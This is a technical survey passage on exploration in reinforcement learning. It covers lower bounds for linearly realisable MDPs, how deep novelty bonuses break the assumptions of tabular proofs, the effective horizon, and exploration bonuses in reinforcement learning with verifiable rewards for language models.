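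When an agent's features predict the optimal values linearly, it has only d weights to learn. That is enough for fast learning in supervised learning, but not always in reinforcement learning. The table shows how the number of samples can grow in the worst case. Here, a simulator lets the agent try any action in any state, while an online agent must first reach that state.

| What the agent can rely on | With a simulator | Online |
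|---|---|---|
| Q∗ is approximately linear | exponential | exponential |
| Q∗ is exactly linear | exponential | exponential |
| Q∗ is exactly linear, and the best action is better by a fixed margin | polynomial | exponential |
| Q∗ is exactly linear, and transitions and rewards are deterministic | polynomial | polynomial |
| The whole MDP is linear | polynomial | polynomial |

The first row comes from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which uses a tree. Each action chooses a branch, and a single leaf has a reward of 1. With 50 two-way choices there are 2⁵⁰ leaves, about 10¹⁵, and the agent can only find the reward by trying them.

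Each state's features can be a random unit vector. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, and about 28,000 dimensions are enough for 2⁵⁰ vectors whose pairwise inner products all lie between −0.1 and 0.1. At each level of the tree, the weights can be the feature vector of the one state on the path to the reward. The predicted value is then 1 for that state and between −0.1 and 0.1 for all the others, whose true value is 0. The features therefore predict every optimal value to within 0.1. The same features would work equally well if the reward were at any other leaf, so they contain no information about where it is.

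The search takes just as long even if the agent knows every transition in advance. The same is true in some environments where a linear rule picks the best action in every state, although an agent that could watch an expert would need only polynomially many examples.

Researchers disagree about how much such examples matter. Jiang and colleagues called earlier exponential lower bounds "fairly pathological". Du and colleagues reply that theirs are "not pathological in nature", because almost any choice of random features makes the tree hard. A network trained on the task might learn better features than random ones, but a small approximation error does not show that its features are better.

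Exact linearity helps if the environment is deterministic. Each surprising episode then provides a new linear equation for the weights, and d independent equations determine them. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy used this to design an algorithm that acts suboptimally in at most d episodes. Approximate equations don't determine the weights in this way, because a small error in each allows the reward to be at a different leaf.

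*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) showed that exact linearity is not enough once rewards are random. Its example environment has exponentially many actions, each with its own nearly orthogonal vector, and one secret action is best in every state. Taking the secret action gives its full value immediately and effectively ends the game. Any other action leads one level deeper into a tree. At the start, the secret action is better than the others by at least 1/4, but this advantage shrinks by a constant factor at each level until it is exponentially small at the last, where random rewards hide it. The agent can either guess the secret action, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or measure the difference at the last level, which takes a number exponential in H.

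An exponential lower bound holds even without a huge number of actions. In *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, Weisz and Szepesvári (2021) prove such a bound once the number of actions reaches the order of d^(1/4) or √H, whichever is smaller, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. For 10,000 features and 100 steps, both are 10. If the number of actions stays fixed and the optimal state values V∗ are linear in the features, their earlier planner TensorPlan needs only polynomially many queries to a simulator.

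*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that an online agent can still need exponentially many samples when the best action is better by a fixed amount in every state. This addresses the objection that the last-level difference in this construction is unrealistically small. With a simulator, the fixed gap makes learning easy. In the paper's example, every action except the secret one ends the episode with probability at least one half. The agent learns about the secret action only by taking it or by surviving to the last step, and the chance of surviving 50 steps without taking it is at most 2⁻⁵⁰.

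Resets like those in Go-Explore would remove this obstacle. An agent that could return to the last state it survived would need between two and six attempts per step on average, because a suitable action succeeds with probability between 1/6 and 1/2. It would reach the last step after a few hundred attempts, and could then identify the secret action by testing enough different actions there.

In these examples, only the optimal values are linear. An algorithm that works backwards from the last step also computes values for other policies, which the features may not be able to represent. In a linear MDP, the Bellman equation turns any value function into a linear one, so the features can represent the regression target at each step. Jin and colleagues show that this property is hard to get from weaker assumptions. In a finite MDP where each state has two actions with different features, the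 Bellman equations of all policies map linear functions to linear functions only if the transitions are linear too.

### Noise that changes over time

The Block MDP assumption allows any amount of noise, as long as it is drawn afresh at each step. But if a television in the room is showing a film, each frame affects the next, so the current frame has to be part of the hidden state. Ten positions in the room combined with 1,000 frames make 10,000 states. Encoding the film would also help HOMER's classifier distinguish real transitions from impostor transitions, which usually don't contain consecutive frames.

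Efroni and colleagues, whose two-track lock counterexample showed the limits of inverse models, defined the exogenous Block MDP for this situation. Its hidden state has a small part that the agent controls and a part, of any size, that changes regardless of the agent's actions. Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination, keeps a list of action sequences, ideally one for each controllable state. It extends every sequence by every action, runs the extended sequences in random order, and trains a classifier to predict from the final observation alone which sequence the agent followed. If the classifier cannot distinguish two sequences, they lead to the same controllable state, and the algorithm drops one. The agent's actions do not affect the film, so the film does not help the classifier predict the sequence.

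With ten controllable states and four actions, the algorithm compares 40 sequences at each step, however long the film is. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the number of controllable states and does not depend on the size of the noise. But the controllable part has to be nearly deterministic, so that a fixed sequence of actions almost always leads to the same controllable state. The coin tosses in HOMER's test lock violate this condition. Mhammedi and colleagues' SimGolf works without this condition but requires resets.

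Predictive Path Elimination also relies on every episode starting in the same controllable state. Levine, Stone and Zhang removed this requirement in *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2025). Their algorithm, STEEL, learns the controllable states during one continuous run, as E3 does in the tabular case. The controllable part must still be deterministic. The number of samples now depends on how quickly the noise becomes independent of its past, so a film that never repeats and whose plot depends on the opening scene would be a difficult source of noise.

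HOMER's guarantee assumes that the agent can solve certain prediction problems. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) examines which of these are needed for computationally efficient exploration. In a Block MDP without resets, regression on pairs of observations is necessary and sufficient under a mild condition. HOMER's classifier solves this kind of problem. If the agent can reset to earlier states, regression on single observations is nearly enough. For linear MDPs with unknown features, the paper gives cryptographic evidence that the corresponding regression on pairs is not sufficient for efficient exploration.

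## Which assumptions of the proofs do deep agents break?

The tabular guarantees depend on every step of their proofs. An agent that recognises every state but never tries a certain action can fail as badly as one that confuses its states. The table compares six steps of the proofs with the three best-known deep bonuses, as their designers applied them to images.

| Step in the proofs | Pseudo-counts | ICM | RND |
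|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising states | Weakened: the density model decides which frames are similar | Weakened: the features can merge different states | Weakened: similarity depends on how the network generalises |
| Counting actions as well as states | Lost: the usual version counts frames only | Weakened: the forward model receives the action but keeps no count | Lost: the error depends only on the frame reached |
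| A bonus that shrinks at the right rate | Weakened: the 1/√N form is right, but N can be wrong | Lost: random outcomes keep the error high | Lost: the rate depends on training |
| Optimism about untried actions | Lost: the bonus comes after the action | Lost: same reason | Lost: same reason |
| Exact planning to the frontier | Weakened: learned values replace planning | Weakened: same reason | Weakened: same reason, though the bonus has its own value function |
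| A fixed learning target | Lost: the bonus changes during training | Lost: the features change too | Lost: the random network is fixed, but the bonus is not |

Giving each state its own input largely restores the assumption in the first row, but that is not enough to make exploration reliable. PPO with RND had such inputs in the two-lock test and still found the larger reward in only about half of its runs.

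### Optimism about actions the agent has never tried

Tabular algorithms such as R-max start every untried action at the highest possible value. In deep agents, a newly initialised network usually outputs values near zero, which is the lowest value an action can have if rewards are never negative.

Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, show how low initial value estimates can stop an agent from exploring. Their example has one state, two actions and one-step episodes. Going left gives a reward of 0.1, and going right gives 1. Both estimates start at zero, and the agent takes the action with the higher estimate, breaking ties at random. With probability one half, it goes left first. This raises the estimate for left above zero while the estimate for right stays at zero, so the agent goes left forever and gets 0.9 less reward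 per episode than it would by going right.

A novelty bonus does not help, because the agent receives it for the action it took. The bonus raises the estimate for left further, and after it fades, the estimate is still at least 0.1. The same is true of any bonus that is never negative. An occasional random action would solve this small problem, but the agent would then be relying on dithering again.

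Raising the bias of a network's last layer can make its initial outputs high. A table keeps an action's high initial value until the agent tries that action, but training a network on some inputs also changes its outputs for others. Rashid and colleagues initialized ten networks to output 3 and trained them on the same few points. Away from those points, the networks' outputs differed widely, and many were no longer optimistic.

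Their algorithm, OPIQ, therefore keeps the optimism outside the network:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C/(n(s, a) + 1)^M

The constant C sets the size of the added value, and M sets how fast it shrinks. The counts come from hash codes or shrunken frames, with a separate count for each action. The agent uses Q⁺ both to choose its actions and to value the next state in the Bellman update, so an untried action also raises the value of actions that lead to its state.

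In the example, suppose C = 1 and M = 2, with no other bonus. After one step left, Q⁺ is 0.1 + 1/4 = 0.35 for left and 0 + 1 = 1 for right, so the agent tries right. Q⁺ for right then becomes 1.25 and never falls below 1, so the agent keeps going right.

This correction is not enough when rewards are random. Suppose left gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while right always gives 0.25. If the first attempt at left gives 0, its Q⁺ falls to 0.25. Q⁺ for right is always slightly above 0.25, so the agent never returns to left, even though left is better on average. OPIQ also adds the usual 1/√n bonus to the reward. With both the correction and the bonus, and M of at least 1, its tabular version has a regret bound of order √(H⁴SAT) over T steps, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the bound for the simpler of Jin and colleagues' two versions of Q-learning.

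Rashid and colleagues tested the deep version of OPIQ in a maze that the agent saw as a 24 × 24 image, with a single reward at the goal. OPIQ found the goal, as did a version that used Q⁺ only to choose actions, but the pseudo-count, RND and Bootstrapped DQN agents all failed. That version differed from the pseudo-count agent only in using Q⁺ to choose actions, so its success is good evidence that optimism about actions made the difference.

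The result on Montezuma's Revenge is harder to interpret. OPIQ reliably reached 12 rooms in 50 million frames, more than the other agents in the experiment, but Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count agent had visited 15 in the same number of frames with a different learner. OPIQ also depends on how states are grouped. If the groups are too small, the agent is optimistic even where the network's estimate is reliable, and if they are too large, it may not be optimistic about places it hasn't explored.

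### Why a bonus on arrival comes too late

Suppose the agent has visited a state 100 times and taken the same action each time. A bonus based on the state's count is only 0.1, which marks the state as familiar. A separate count for each action would show that the agent has never tried the other action.

Wahab and colleagues call the missing incentive to try such an action "first-visit optimism". A bonus on arrival can encourage the agent to return to a place but not to go there for the first time, unless the network happens to generalise helpfully. Learning a separate value function for the bonus, as RND does, doesn't solve this, because that function learns from bonuses the agent has already received.

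The VBE paper proves that, with a large enough bonus scale, any given action's initial value, including the bonus, exceeds any chosen threshold with high probability. The required scale grows roughly with the square root of the number of features in the network's last layer. The proof covers only the start of training. In the paper's experiments the bonuses always shrank to zero, but the paper reports no known theory that guarantees this while the policy is changing.

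### A reward that keeps changing

In an MDP, the expected reward for an action in a given state does not change over time. A novelty bonus violates this assumption because it shrinks with experience. Tabular algorithms such as UCBVI also change their bonuses, but they then solve the whole planning problem again with the new bonuses held fixed. A deep agent instead adjusts its value estimates gradually, and the targets have often changed before the estimates reach them.

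Stored experience makes this worse if the replay memory keeps each bonus as it was when the agent received it. After n visits with a bonus of 1/√n, the average stored bonus is about 2/√n, twice the current one. If the bonus shrinks as 1/n, the average after 10,000 visits is almost ten times the current bonus. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) also notes that bonuses for reaching new areas persist in the agent's value estimates. Rashid and colleagues recomputed the bonuses whenever they reused old experience, which corrects the stored rewards but not the outdated values of later states.

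Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, also point out that the bonus makes even a fully observable environment partially observable, because it depends on counts that the agent cannot see. They compare this to an environment whose rewards differ between odd and even time steps, where a policy that depends only on the current state, and not on the time, cannot be optimal.

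SOFE gives the agent its visit counts as an extra input. In a maze that required 75 coordinated actions, PPO and A2C with count bonuses came close to optimal performance only with this input. The same was true of PPO with a memory network, although such a network could in principle have learned to keep its own counts. Part of the benefit may come from showing the agent where it has already been, rather than from making the reward stable.

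A second approach trains two policies. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* by Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), one policy explores with the bonus, while the other learns from the same data using only the environment's reward. The changing bonus doesn't affect the second policy, but the first still has to adapt to it. On a DeepSea grid of size 30, where the best possible return is 0.99, the best SOFE agent averaged 0.42 and the best agent with two policies averaged 0.10. But the spread around SOFE's average was 0.33, and on a grid of size 14 the two-policy method did better, with 0.95 against 0.78.

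Schäfer and colleagues also found that agents with a single policy were sensitive to the size of the bonus and how fast it shrank. A bonus that shrank slowly disrupted learning, and one that shrank quickly hardly affected exploration. Researchers usually search for settings that work, and Schäfer and colleagues argue that this search is itself a form of exploration. Researchers may choose the settings that happen to lead the agent to the reward, and the published sample counts leave out the samples used in the search.

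A changing target can also damage the network. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested partial resets in a U-shaped maze, the agent without resets had a growing share of nearly inactive neurons during training.

### When the observation is not the state

Sometimes the observations themselves leave out information about the state. If all 20 states of the lock looked the same, an agent counting visits would treat them as one state. A policy based only on the current observation could not learn when to switch from one action to the other.

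The agent could treat its whole history as the state, since the history contains everything it has observed. But with two actions and two possible observations, there are 4²⁰ histories of 20 steps, or about a trillion, so a bound that is polynomial in the number of states is of little use. Deep agents instead take several recent frames as input or use a network with memory, but neither guarantees that the agent retains the information it needs.

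Hidden information can also make a count bonus reward the wrong behaviour. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* describes a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, or it can keep the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows.

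The display produces more varied observations, so it earns a larger count bonus in the long run. Over any horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the paper's pseudo-count bonus skips the inspection, so better optimisation would not help. In a tabular MDP, each visit to a rarely tried state-action pair provides evidence about its unknown transitions, but observing the display provides no evidence about anything unknown. Rewarding total information gain avoids this problem if there are finitely many possible environments and the agent's prior gives each a positive probability.

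### When the bonus changes the best policy

Deep agents usually maximise the environment's reward plus λ times the bonus, where the experimenter chooses λ. Suppose an exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while a corridor gives no reward but a bonus of 0.1 per step for 20 steps. Ignoring discounting, the corridor is worth 2λ, so if λ is above 0.5, the agent should avoid the exit.

In the tabular proofs, the bonus makes exploration look best only until the counts have grown, and its size comes from a confidence interval. In deep agents, the bonus weight λ is a setting with no such basis, and its best value differs between tasks. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding RND to PPO greatly raised its score on Montezuma's Revenge but lowered it on James Bond.

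Chen and colleagues' algorithm, EIPO, tries to maximise reward plus bonus using only policies that earn as much task reward as possible. The agent does not know this maximum, so it also trains a second policy on the task reward alone. EIPO gives the task reward more weight if the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the second policy, and less weight if it earns more. They report consistent improvements across 61 Atari games.

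An extra reward of the right form leaves the best policy unchanged, however large it is. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this holds for potential-based shaping,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function of the state. When these rewards are added up over an episode of N steps, with discounting, all the intermediate terms cancel and leave γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is zero at the end of every episode, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. As *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, intrinsic rewards may not have this form, and they can therefore change which policy is optimal.

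*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem and used it to convert novelty bonuses. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that the conversion essentially subtracts all the accumulated bonuses at the last step of the episode. In the example, the agent earns 2λ in the corridor and then loses it, so the exit is best for every λ. In two small grid environments, the converted bonus prevented the agent from settling on a worse policy.

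*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) adds that a converged agent cannot exploit such a bonus at the expense of the task. The same property limits the bonus's use for exploration, because an agent with exact values would expect the final deduction and have no reason to seek novelty. The converted bonus can therefore help only while the values are still inaccurate, and it does not replace the optimism in the tabular proofs.

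A bonus can also be harmless without conversion if it always increases along with the reward. Christensen and two colleagues prove this for a simplified version of their symbol-repeating task, in which each further correct symbol adds reward and never lowers the total bonus.

### Problems that are easier than the worst case

Deep agents also solve many problems by random exploration, even though it can take exponentially long in the worst case. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) investigated which bounds predict when random exploration succeeds. They assembled 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 MiniGrid tasks. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so a program could list every state and calculate the bounds exactly.

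In 104 of these environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest expected return, assuming random actions afterwards. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The researchers turned this observation into an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It chooses the actions of an episode one at a time:

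1. Starting from the actions chosen so far, it tries every possible sequence of k further actions.
2. After each sequence, it plays at random until the episode ends. It repeats this m times and averages the returns.
3. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next time step.

With A actions and T steps per episode, GORP takes T²·A^k·m steps in total, or T²·A^H where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H, over all choices of k and m, for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

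For the 20-state lock, the effective horizon is about 20, ignoring logarithmic terms, because random play almost never reaches the reward even after a correct first action. If every correct action gave a reward of 1, random play would collect about 2 on average after a correct first action and nothing after a wrong one. A few trials would then be enough to identify the correct action, and the effective horizon would hardly grow with the length of the lock. This would remain true if the agent received all its reward at the end of the episode, so the lock is hard because partial success goes unrewarded, not because the reward is delayed.

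In the first 50 steps of Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst-case bound on the number of training steps needed is about 10²⁵, and the bound based on the effective horizon is about 180 million. PPO and DQN (the basic deep Q-learner) each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

The next table shows how well each bound ranked the environments by the number of steps each agent needed, using only the environments that agent solved. The last column gives the median factor by which the bound differed from PPO's result.

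| Predictor | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Median factor, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, about T·A^T/2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Time for random play to try every state-action pair | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million |
| Planning window that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 |
| R-max, S·A·T | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Effective horizon, T²·A^H | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |
| Steps needed by the other deep agent | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

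The R-max bound is closest in size but is a poor guide to which environments are harder. It grows with the number of states, and a random explorer often doesn't need to visit most of them. The effective horizon ranks the environments by difficulty for PPO or DQN about as well as the other agent's results do. It also predicted with 86% accuracy whether each agent would succeed within five million steps. Always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN.

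The effective horizon was less accurate at predicting how much shaping rewards would change the number of steps in MiniGrid. Its correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, while the planning-window bound reached 0.70 for DQN. The effective horizon also leaves out generalisation between similar states.

A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), made the environments random by repeating the previous action 25% of the time. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values still gave at least 95% of the best return. The paper's algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random, learns these values by regression and improves them with a few Bellman updates. It only requires the network to generalise to new data from the same distribution, which neural networks usually do well. SQIRL succeeded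 in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none where both failed.

These results help explain why epsilon-greedy exploration did about as well as novelty bonuses on many Atari games, but they do not show that exploration is easy in general. PPO and DQN both failed to solve 36 of the 155 original environments. In problems like the lock, the effective horizon is as long as the full horizon.

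### Design principles or the wrong problems?

Some researchers use the tabular theory to guide the design of deep agents. Rashid and colleagues started from a provably efficient form of Q-learning and looked for what deep agents lacked. Restoring optimism in action selection was enough to solve a maze that the pseudo-count agent had failed to solve. Diaz-Bone and colleagues likewise argue that the theory is right to focus on uncertainty about long-term value, and that the challenge is getting neural networks to represent it reliably.

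The theory does not always predict what helps, though. Removing OPIQ's 1/√n bonus made the agent significantly worse in the deterministic maze, even though the theory implies that the bonus is needed only when rewards or transitions are random. Rashid and colleagues suggest that the bonus made the values easier to learn.

Laidlaw and colleagues criticize the theory for focusing mostly on the hardest environments in a class and on algorithms that explore strategically, when practical agents often explore at random and succeed. The guarantees for strategic exploration also require strong structure in the environment, which limits how far they can explain or improve agents with neural networks. They propose studying the properties of the environments that deep agents do solve.

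The better approach depends partly on the task's effective horizon. If it is short, random exploration and a good learner may be enough, and an exploration bonus can distract the agent from the reward. If it is close to the full horizon, the agent needs to explore more deliberately. But researchers usually cannot calculate the effective horizon of a new task, because that requires a complete table of its states, transitions and rewards.

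## Do novelty bonuses help language models learn to reason?

A language model can learn to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a solution, a program checks the final answer, and training makes solutions that pass more likely. The reward is sparse because the model receives a single 1 or 0 at the end of a solution that may run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

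If we treat text generation as an MDP, the state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. The agent therefore knows every transition and only has to learn which complete texts earn the reward. But two long solutions to the same question usually diverge after a few words and never share a state again, so almost all visit counts are zero.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a network that picked tokens at random would write a given 100-token solution with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. A pretrained model may solve a hard question once in a thousand attempts because it has already learned from a huge amount of text. The agents in earlier sections, by contrast, started with no knowledge of their environment.

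### One success in a thousand attempts

A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each question and scores each one relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one solution in a group of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong solution gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

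At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, with 16 samples and 64% with 1,024. With groups of 16, the question therefore provides a signal about once in 63 visits. Groups of 1,024 solve this problem but require 64 times as many samples. They do little for a question with a success rate of one in a million, where they contain a correct solution only 0.1% of the time.

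### What the base model has to cover

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how far training depends on the model it starts from, called the base model. They measure the base model's coverage by

C = the largest value of π∗(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)

over all questions x and responses y. Here π_ref is the base model and π∗ is the best policy when the agent pays a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. If π∗ gives a solution probability 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.001, C is at least 500. A small C means good coverage.

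The analysis separately counts how many responses the algorithm samples and how many it submits for a reward. It assumes a simple class of models, equivalent to a network with d features in which training changes only the last layer.

Good coverage is necessary for efficient computation, but not for learning from a small number of rewards. The XPO algorithm needs a number of rewards that is polynomial in d however poor the coverage is, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm must sample on the order of C responses in the worst case, up to a ceiling set by β, unless it checks a constant fraction of all possible responses. In their example, only one hidden response earns a high reward. The algorithm can either sample from the base model until that response appears or search the model's possible parameters, which takes a number of attempts exponential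 in d.

Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit:

1. It samples many pairs of responses from the base model and measures how new the difference between their features is, using an elliptical bonus.
2. It asks for rewards only when this novelty exceeds a threshold. The number of such pairs is polynomial in d, however many the algorithm samples.
3. It fits a reward model to the results and uses it to choose among further samples from the base model. Where the reward model is still uncertain, it ignores the model's estimate.

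The number of reward checks does not depend on C, while the number of samples is proportional to it. The bonus therefore reduces the number of checks but not the amount of computation. This is useful if each check requires an expert or a laboratory, but much less useful if a program can do the check by comparing two numbers in a fraction of a second.

Another theorem covers algorithms that add a bonus to the training objective and explore only with the resulting models. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no such algorithm can be efficient in both data and computation on every problem in this class. The proof constructs features that make every model put nearly all its probability on a useless response unless its parameters come close to solving a hard logic problem. SpannerSampling avoids this because it filters the base model's samples instead of searching for a model that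 explores. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that a bonus in the reward fails on ordinary mathematics questions.

Coverage can be much better for single tokens than for whole responses. If π∗ is at most twice as likely as the base model to choose any given token, C can still reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for a response of 100 tokens. Foster and colleagues prove that if π∗ has a suitable token-by-token form and the algorithm can restart from any partial response, the work it must do can depend on the factor of 2 instead of on C. Restarting is easy with text, so language models can benefit from resets without a special simulator.

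### Does training find new solutions?

The standard test is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time, as in this invented example with two questions:

| | Success rate, question A | Success rate, question B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
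| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their base models with few samples, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. This held across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 samples. In another run, training raised pass@1 on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

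Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large k, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest questions it got right. On the easy benchmark GSM8K, 24 of 25 such questions had at least one correct chain of reasoning. The gap remained when they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

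Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find but did not add new ones. They have strong evidence that existing solutions became more likely. To support the claim that RLVR added no new ones, they show that the trained model's solutions are likely under the base model, but they tested this on only two questions. A solution with nonzero probability can also be too rare to find in practice.

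*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve other questions, and over time these losses increasingly offset the gains. The average can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new questions. Restricting updates to questions with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

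*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. The suggested reason is that models usually see worked solutions to the same questions before RLVR starts, which leaves little to discover. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started from pretrained models in their mathematics experiments. In addition, k = 32 may be too small to show the curves crossing. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes another reply, ProRL, which argues that much longer training can enable a model to solve questions that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

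The disagreement continued into November 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its pass@1 by 2.1 points but left its pass@64 below the base model's. The test cost about three dollars, so the paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning "does not expand" a model's abilities is much too general. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed the final output distribution but not how models represent arithmetic errors internally.

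### How diversity loss spreads

It is not obvious why training should make any question harder. When every sampled answer to a question is wrong, GRPO makes no update on that question. If training on other questions did not affect this one, the model would keep its original chance of solving it.

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted the training questions that a model solved at least once during training, and compared this with how many the unchanged base model solved given the same number of samples. The model in training was ahead at first, but the base model eventually solved more. The model in training also produced fewer distinct answers to the questions it had not yet solved. As it settles on one answer to the questions it can solve, its answers to the others become less varied too, because the same weights produce all of them. Detachment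 in game-playing agents has a similar cause.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that concentrating the model's output distribution helps on easy questions, but the distribution needs to stay varied on questions at the edge of the model's ability.

### Counting final answers

Although solutions almost never repeat, answers do. Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even in a large number of samples. They therefore count N(x, a), the number of times the model has given answer a to question x, and add a bonus proportional to

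min(1, 1/√N(x, a))

They also exclude the answer's tokens from the update, because otherwise the model could earn the bonus by attaching a new answer to the same reasoning.

This bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not reliably improve its test scores. In the tabular proofs, the 1/√N term compensates for noise in rewards and transitions. Here there is no noise, so a single attempt shows that an answer is wrong, but the bonus keeps rewarding the model for repeating it. Song and colleagues suspect that this repetition hurts generalisation.

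One remedy subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus for its first three appearances, nothing for the fourth and a penalty after that. Another remedy uses only the current group of answers, and penalises an answer for each other time it appears there. The table gives test scores at the end of training, averaged over three runs. The Llama model was trained on an easy set of questions, and the Qwen model on a harder one.

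| Method | Llama 8B, pass@1 | Llama 8B, pass@32 | Qwen 7B, pass@1 | Qwen 7B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5% | 39.5% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus | 23.3% | 42.5% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Count bonus minus a constant | 22.8% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Group penalty | 23.8% | 42.6% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

The gains are 1 to 3 points, with standard deviations of up to 1.8 points. Part of the benefit is that the bonuses slow a decline. On Llama, GRPO's pass@32 peaked at 46.5% and then fell to 39.5%, while pass@32 with the group penalty fell from 46.7% to 42.6%.

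The two remedies resemble the lifelong and episodic bonuses for game-playing agents and have similar weaknesses. With a historical count, the model can fill a whole group with the answer it has given least often, while with a group penalty it can repeat the same varied set of wrong answers in every group.

Song and colleagues also trained on 996 questions that the base model had failed in all 512 attempts. The bonuses had their largest effect here, and the model solved more of these questions than it did with GRPO. But training on this set, with or without a bonus, did not meaningfully improve results on the test questions.

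In their theory, the benefit of counting answers depends on how well the model generalises between solutions with the same answer. Suppose there are K possible solutions but only m possible answers. If learning about one solution gives the model no information about others with the same answer, regret can still grow in proportion to K in the worst case. If seeing an answer once lets the model recognise every solution that leads to it, regret over T attempts is at most of order √(mT log T). Real models generalise to a degree between these two extremes.

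### Measuring novelty in hidden states

Counting answers cannot distinguish two different proofs of the same result. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the elliptical bonus to the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes as it processes text. The method averages the last layer's vectors over a solution and compresses the result to 512 numbers.

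The first test of the bonus involved no training. The model wrote a large pool of solutions, and the algorithm repeatedly picked the one least like those it had already picked. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, this improved checking efficiency, measured by the number of solutions checked before finding a correct one, by more than 50% on four of five benchmarks. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, probably because their hidden states contain less information about what a solution means. The method also failed when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, where incoherent text looked new without being correct.

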